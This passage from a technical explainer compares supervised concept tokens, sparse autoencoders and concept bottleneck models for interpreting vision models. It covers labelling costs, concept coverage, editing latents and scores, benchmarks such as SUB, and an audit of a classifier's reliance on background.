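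To test these pictures, they asked GPT-5.6-Terra which of two similar photographs would activate a latent more. On bird and car datasets, adding the edited pictures to the most activating examples raised its accuracy by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Adding ordinary photographs with low activation raised it by 4 to 7 points. On ImageNet, the edited pictures lowered accuracy for DINOv3 and raised it slightly for SigLIP 2.

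## How do the three approaches compare in labels needed, coverage and editing?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and supervised tokens like those of Concept-SAE can describe an existing model, whereas a concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a model in its own right. Many of the practical differences follow from this.

| | Supervised tokens | Sparse dictionaries | Concept bottleneck models |
|---|---|---|---|
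| Who supplies the names | People or a language model, before training | People or a program, after training | People or a language model, before training |
| Labels for training | Presence of each concept, often with masks | None | Presence of each concept |
| Concepts nobody listed | Go into free tokens, if there are any | May get a latent, perhaps with a poor name | Go missing, or leak into the scores or an extra channel |
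| Original model | Unchanged in Concept-SAE, retrained in most attention-based designs | Unchanged | Replaced or retrained |
| Accuracy lost | None in Concept-SAE until someone swaps in a rebuilt activation | None until someone swaps in a rebuilt activation | From almost none to most of it, depending on the list |
| What a user edits | A concept score, which changes the activation | A latent's value, which changes the activation | A concept score, which changes the class prediction |

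### Existing models and new ones

The choice often depends on whether the original model must stay unchanged. A CBM can't explain a classifier already in use, because a CBM's concept scores explain only its own predictions. If the classifier can be replaced, a CBM can take its place and compute every prediction from concept scores.

CBMs are less accurate than ordinary networks, by an amount that depends heavily on the concept list. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, compared several bottleneck designs with ordinary networks. On the animal photographs of AwA2, a CBM was right 97% of the time and the ordinary network 98%. On CUB the figures were 65% and 80%, and on a task with handwritten digits they were 23% and 94%. The digit concepts used in training were probably too coarse to determine the answer. A concept embedding model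 (CEM) reached 76% on CUB and 92% on the digits, but its vectors can carry information that is not reflected in its concept scores.

### Labels and coverage

Labelling all 312 CUB attributes in each of its 11,788 photographs takes about 3.7 million yes-or-no answers. Labelling the 112 attributes that most CBMs use by species takes only 22,400, one per attribute and species, but treats every bird of a species as identical. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 of these attributes and found that, in photographs of species that are supposed to have the attribute, annotators had marked it only 57.5% of the time.

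Masks take more work to produce. Covering all of CelebA would require more than seven million, with one per image for each of Concept-SAE's 37 facial features. Ding and colleagues used other models to produce the masks, so those models' errors carry over to the tokens.

An SAE can be trained without labels, but using it tends to require them. To find the latents for a particular concept, a researcher needs either images with and without the concept, or a program that names the latents and someone to catch its mistakes.

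An SAE can also miss concepts, even though it doesn't start from a list. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that an SAE captured 96.3% of the concepts in Broden, the image collection behind Network Dissection, but did poorly on broader lists of the kind users might write. Klotz and colleagues also found that linear probes could detect bird attributes that no small group of latents isolated. Labels are probably the better choice for checking twenty known concepts, while a dictionary makes more sense for someone who doesn't yet know what to look for.

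### Correcting a score in a CBM

If a CBM misses a hooked bill, a bird expert can correct the score, and the class predictor then recalculates the species. Suppose the model gives 0.9 for "white belly" and 0.2 for "hooked bill", and calculates

gull = 1.5 × belly and albatross = 1.0 × belly + 1.0 × bill

The gull scores 1.35 and the albatross 1.1, so the model predicts "gull". Setting the "hooked bill" score to 1 raises the albatross to 1.9 and changes the prediction to "albatross". In a CEM, the same edit gives the class predictor the "present" vector for "hooked bill" instead of a single score, along with anything else that vector encodes.

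Correcting concept scores is a weaker test of whether the model uses a concept than it might seem. A plain CBM's class predictor receives only concept scores, so at least some of them must affect its predictions. Correction shows whether the predictor treats a score as the concept it is named after. In one of Parisini and colleagues' models it clearly didn't, since correcting every score made the predictions much worse. Even if correcting the score for a bird's bill improves the prediction, that doesn't show that the model based its original score on the bill.

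### Birds with one attribute replaced

SUB changes the image instead of the concept scores, which the model still predicts. It contains 38,400 generated images of 33 CUB species, each with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

An image generator asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two pictures in parallel, the blue jay and a second bird for which the new attribute is easy to draw. The generator starts from noise and removes it step by step. At each step, the method averages the two noise estimates wherever they are similar, which lets the yellow crown carry over to the blue jay. The method weakens this link as the pictures take shape and discards the second picture at the end. A vision-language model checked the results. The researchers kept the best 50 of 500 images for each combination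 of species and attribute, and had people review samples. This left 768 combinations.

A plain CBM with independent training matched 96.7% of the labels on CUB's own test photographs. On SUB, it detected the replacement attribute in 40.8% of cases and the absence of the original in 51.6%. A jointly trained CBM scored 34.3% and 54.0%, a CEM 45.7% and 87.2%, and people 94.0% and 96.8%. Training on other kinds of labels never raised a plain CBM above 40.8% for the replacement attribute. So a CBM will often report a blue crown on a bird whose crown is clearly yellow. This would be expected if it recognises the species first and infers the attributes from it.

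A model that always answered "absent" would score 0% on new attributes and 100% on old ones, so models should be judged on both scores. A CBM with a separate network for each concept scored 0.4% and 100%, so it almost never reported any of these attributes. The two scores average 66% for the CEM, but only 46% and 44% for the plain CBMs. Bader and colleagues are therefore too harsh on the CEM when they describe all the models as worse than chance because a coin flip would detect the new attribute half the time.

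Some of the drop may also come from the images being artificial. Bader and colleagues chose species that a separate classifier always recognised in generated pictures, which helps but doesn't show that a CBM detects attributes as well in those pictures as in real photos. The CBM's scores on generated birds with nothing replaced would be a useful baseline.

CLIP and similar models did better, though not well. When choosing among the options for one attribute, the best model picked the new option 46.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for guessing and 92.4% for people. This is a problem for label-free CBMs, which get their training labels from models of this kind.

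### Changing a latent and decoding it

To edit a latent, a researcher encodes the activation x, changes one value from z to z′, decodes the result and passes it to the rest of the model. The SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, so the decoded activation would differ from the original even without an edit. Adding the reconstruction error back solves this and leaves

x′ = x + (z′ − z)d

where d is the latent's direction. In the earlier toy example, x was (1, 2) and the "stripes" latent had a value of 2.2 and the direction (0.6, 0.8). Setting it to zero gives (−0.32, 0.24), which is exactly the part of x that the SAE had failed to explain. If that part also contains traces of stripes, they survive the edit.

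Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, made edits of this kind in CLIP, using a linear classifier that identified 79.9% of CUB's birds. In a picture of a blue jay, they selected the wing and found a latent whose most activating images showed blue feathers. Suppressing it changed the prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a "yellow feathers" latent changed the prediction for a tropical kingbird to gray kingbird. They also edited DINOv2 with a classifier that labels each patch. Without its "sand" latent, the model labelled a beach as "earth, ground" and "water", and the labels for the rest of the picture hardly changed.

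The bird edits are persuasive because they produce the answer an ornithologist would predict, which a random disturbance would be unlikely to do. But these are selected cases without an overall success rate. The sand result is also less impressive than it looks, because setting a latent to zero does nothing on patches where it was already inactive, and the edited patches could affect the others in only one remaining layer.

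Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) measured how often steering works in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. They set one latent to a high value on every patch and recorded how CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words changed. The steerability score is the sum of the squared changes. If nearly all the probability moves to one word, the score is close to 1, and if it divides evenly among four words, the score is about 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. In a late layer, 1,322 of 12,000 latents scored above 0.10, and about 100 of them moved almost all the probability to a single word.

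Steering a quarter of the latents in that layer reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while steering a quarter of the model's own neurons reached about 50. Joseph and colleagues present this as a major advantage of the SAE. However, the SAE has 64 times as many latents as the layer has neurons, so it reached about 11 times as many words by steering 64 times as many units. The score also doesn't account for meaning, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. A latent that equally raises "carrot" and "organization" scores as well as one that equally raises two synonyms.

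Their most useful edit was a defence against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a word such as "tiger" on a picture to mislead CLIP. Setting 495 of the 49,152 latents to zero raised accuracy on three sets of such pictures from 66% to 72%, 63% to 67% and 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 percentage points. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) also reports higher accuracy on three datasets after SAE-based changes to CLIP's CLS token, without using any concept labels. Gains like these show that an edit is useful, but not that any one latent is named correctly.

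### Edits outside the normal range

An edit can change the predicted class even if the model barely uses the latent in ordinary photographs. Suppose a latent normally lies between 0 and 3, and each unit adds 0.02 to the score for "dragon". In an ordinary photograph, it contributes at most 0.06. If an edit sets the latent to 150, it contributes 3, which may be enough to make "dragon" the top prediction.

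Joseph and colleagues used a strength of 150 because larger values changed nothing further. Transformers rescale their tokens, which would explain this plateau. If a token has length 10, adding 150 units of a latent direction at right angles to it gives a vector of length 150.3. Shrinking this back to length 10 leaves the original content at 7% of its former size, so any photograph would produce nearly the same answer. Such an edit shows what CLIP associates with the direction on its own, but not how much the direction matters at its normal values.

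Unusual activations can also make edits fail. Many latents either had no visible effect at full strength or spread probability over hundreds of words, and Joseph and colleagues mention activations far from the training data as one possible reason. A safer test raises the latent gradually within its range on real images and changes randomly chosen latents by the same amount for comparison. Setting a latent to zero gives it a normal value, but the resulting combination of latents may still be unusual, since no real blue jay has all the usual features except the blue. CBMs have a milder version of the problem, because a jointly trained class predictor may never have received a concept score of exactly 1 during training.

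A model may use a concept even if editing it doesn't change the prediction. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested eight latents for features such as landing gear and cabin windows in an aircraft classifier. Blurring the region around a latent's strongest response changed the predicted aircraft in 22.0% of images, compared with 4.5% for a random region. Setting the latent to zero everywhere never changed the prediction. Blurring removes everything in the region, while zeroing a latent removes one direction and leaves any related latents in place. Sharma picked the eight latents by hand from a single model, so the difference may be smaller or larger for other latents or models.

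### An audit for background

Suppose an auditor suspects that a bird classifier recognises ducks partly by the water around them.

With supervised tokens, the auditor can test for water directly only if "water" is on the concept list. This is feasible, since Concept-SAE's ImageNet list already includes "snow background". The auditor trains the token on labels and masks, sets its score to zero for photographs of ducks and checks whether the predictions change. The auditor should compare these predictions with those from the rebuilt activation before the edit, and with those after an equal change to an unrelated concept. If the predictions change from ducks to other birds, the classifier was using whatever the token encodes. If they don't, the test is inconclusive, because the free tokens may still encode water.

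With an SAE, the auditor can look through the latents for backgrounds nobody thought of, such as reeds or a jetty. Joseph and colleagues ran a similar test on CLIP with Waterbirds, a dataset that places cut-out CUB birds on photographs of land or water. They selected latents that were more active on one kind of background than the other, set them to zero and measured accuracy for each combination of bird and background. This required background labels.

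In the worst combination, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 24.6%, and overall accuracy rose from 68.8% to 72.0%. These are the best results from twelve layers, and the researchers picked the best SAE for each layer, so a gain of two points could be partly luck. When they allowed the other combinations to lose up to 4% accuracy, the worst combination reached 36.6%. The auditor would learn that these latents contribute to the problem, but most of the problem remained after they were removed. Other latents may also encode the background, or CLIP may misclassify these pictures for another reason.

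The auditor can't use a CBM to answer the question about the existing classifier. A CBM could replace that classifier, but CUB's attributes describe only birds, so a CBM trained on them has no score for water. Its explanations would list bills and bellies even if its "webbed feet" score depended on the pond. Adding "water" to the concept list gives users a score they can inspect and correct, though the other scores may still depend on the background.

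A simpler test, which needs no concepts, is to change the background behind the bird. CLIP's 22.4% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background suggested that the model relied on the background before anyone trained an SAE. The internal methods are worth the extra work if the auditor wants to find which part of the model carries the background information, or to remove that information.

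### Combining the approaches

Several hybrids are designed to combine the coverage of a dictionary with the control of a named list. The simplest approach, used in Discover-then-Name and CFM, puts a classifier on top of an SAE's automatically named latents, so its explanations are only as good as those names.

*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* keeps part of an SAE and adds the missing names by training a second autoencoder beside it, using labels for the concepts a user has asked for. The paper reports better coverage and steering than the SAE alone. Like Concept-SAE, the method combines named and unnamed units.

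Hill and colleagues use SAEs to divide broad concepts into narrower ones. They first train a CEM on coarse labels such as "contains vegetables". They then train one SAE on the concept's vectors from images where the CEM detects vegetables, and another on those from images where it doesn't. If a latent in the first SAE responds to onions, the images that activate it get the new label "contains onions". Finally, they train a hierarchical CEM (HiCEM) on the old and new labels. When a user corrects "onions" to present, the HiCEM also sets "vegetables" to present and replaces the vector for vegetables with the one for onions.

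On CUB, HiCEM classified 74% of the birds correctly, compared with 76% for the original CEM. A CEM given the same new labels without the hierarchy reached 79%, but correcting the new concepts helped HiCEM more than it helped this CEM. The new concepts had an average AUC of 0.85 on CUB, compared with 0.81 for a HiCEM without the SAE's labels. On AwA2, the averages were 0.88 and 0.73.

These averages somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Hill and colleagues kept only the latents that matched a held-back human label with an AUC above 0.7. They therefore used annotations to help choose concepts that the method is meant to find without them. On ImageNet, which has no such labels, they asked 20 people to judge the results. Participants accepted 60.6% of the new names as examples of the broader concept and judged another 7.3% to mean the same as it, which adds no detail. They agreed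 that an image showed its new concept in 54.8% of cases, compared with 0.9% for random images. At these rates, someone would still have to check the names before relying on them for corrections.

### Why there is no ranking

Most published comparisons cover only one approach. Hill and colleagues compare bottleneck models with each other, and SUB tests bottlenecks and vision-language models but no SAEs. Klotz and colleagues run a similar test on SAEs with edited bird images, but the TAPAScore measures whether groups of latents switch on and off, while SUB measures whether a model identifies the right attribute. Ding and colleagues compare Concept-SAE with a CEM on faces, using a localisation ratio that neither bird benchmark includes.

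These numbers don't support a ranking of the three approaches. A fair test would use one set of images with known edits, such as SUB's, and give each method the same labels and underlying network. It would also need to score detecting a change separately from influencing the model's prediction, because a method can detect that a bird's crown has turned yellow without affecting which species the model predicts.
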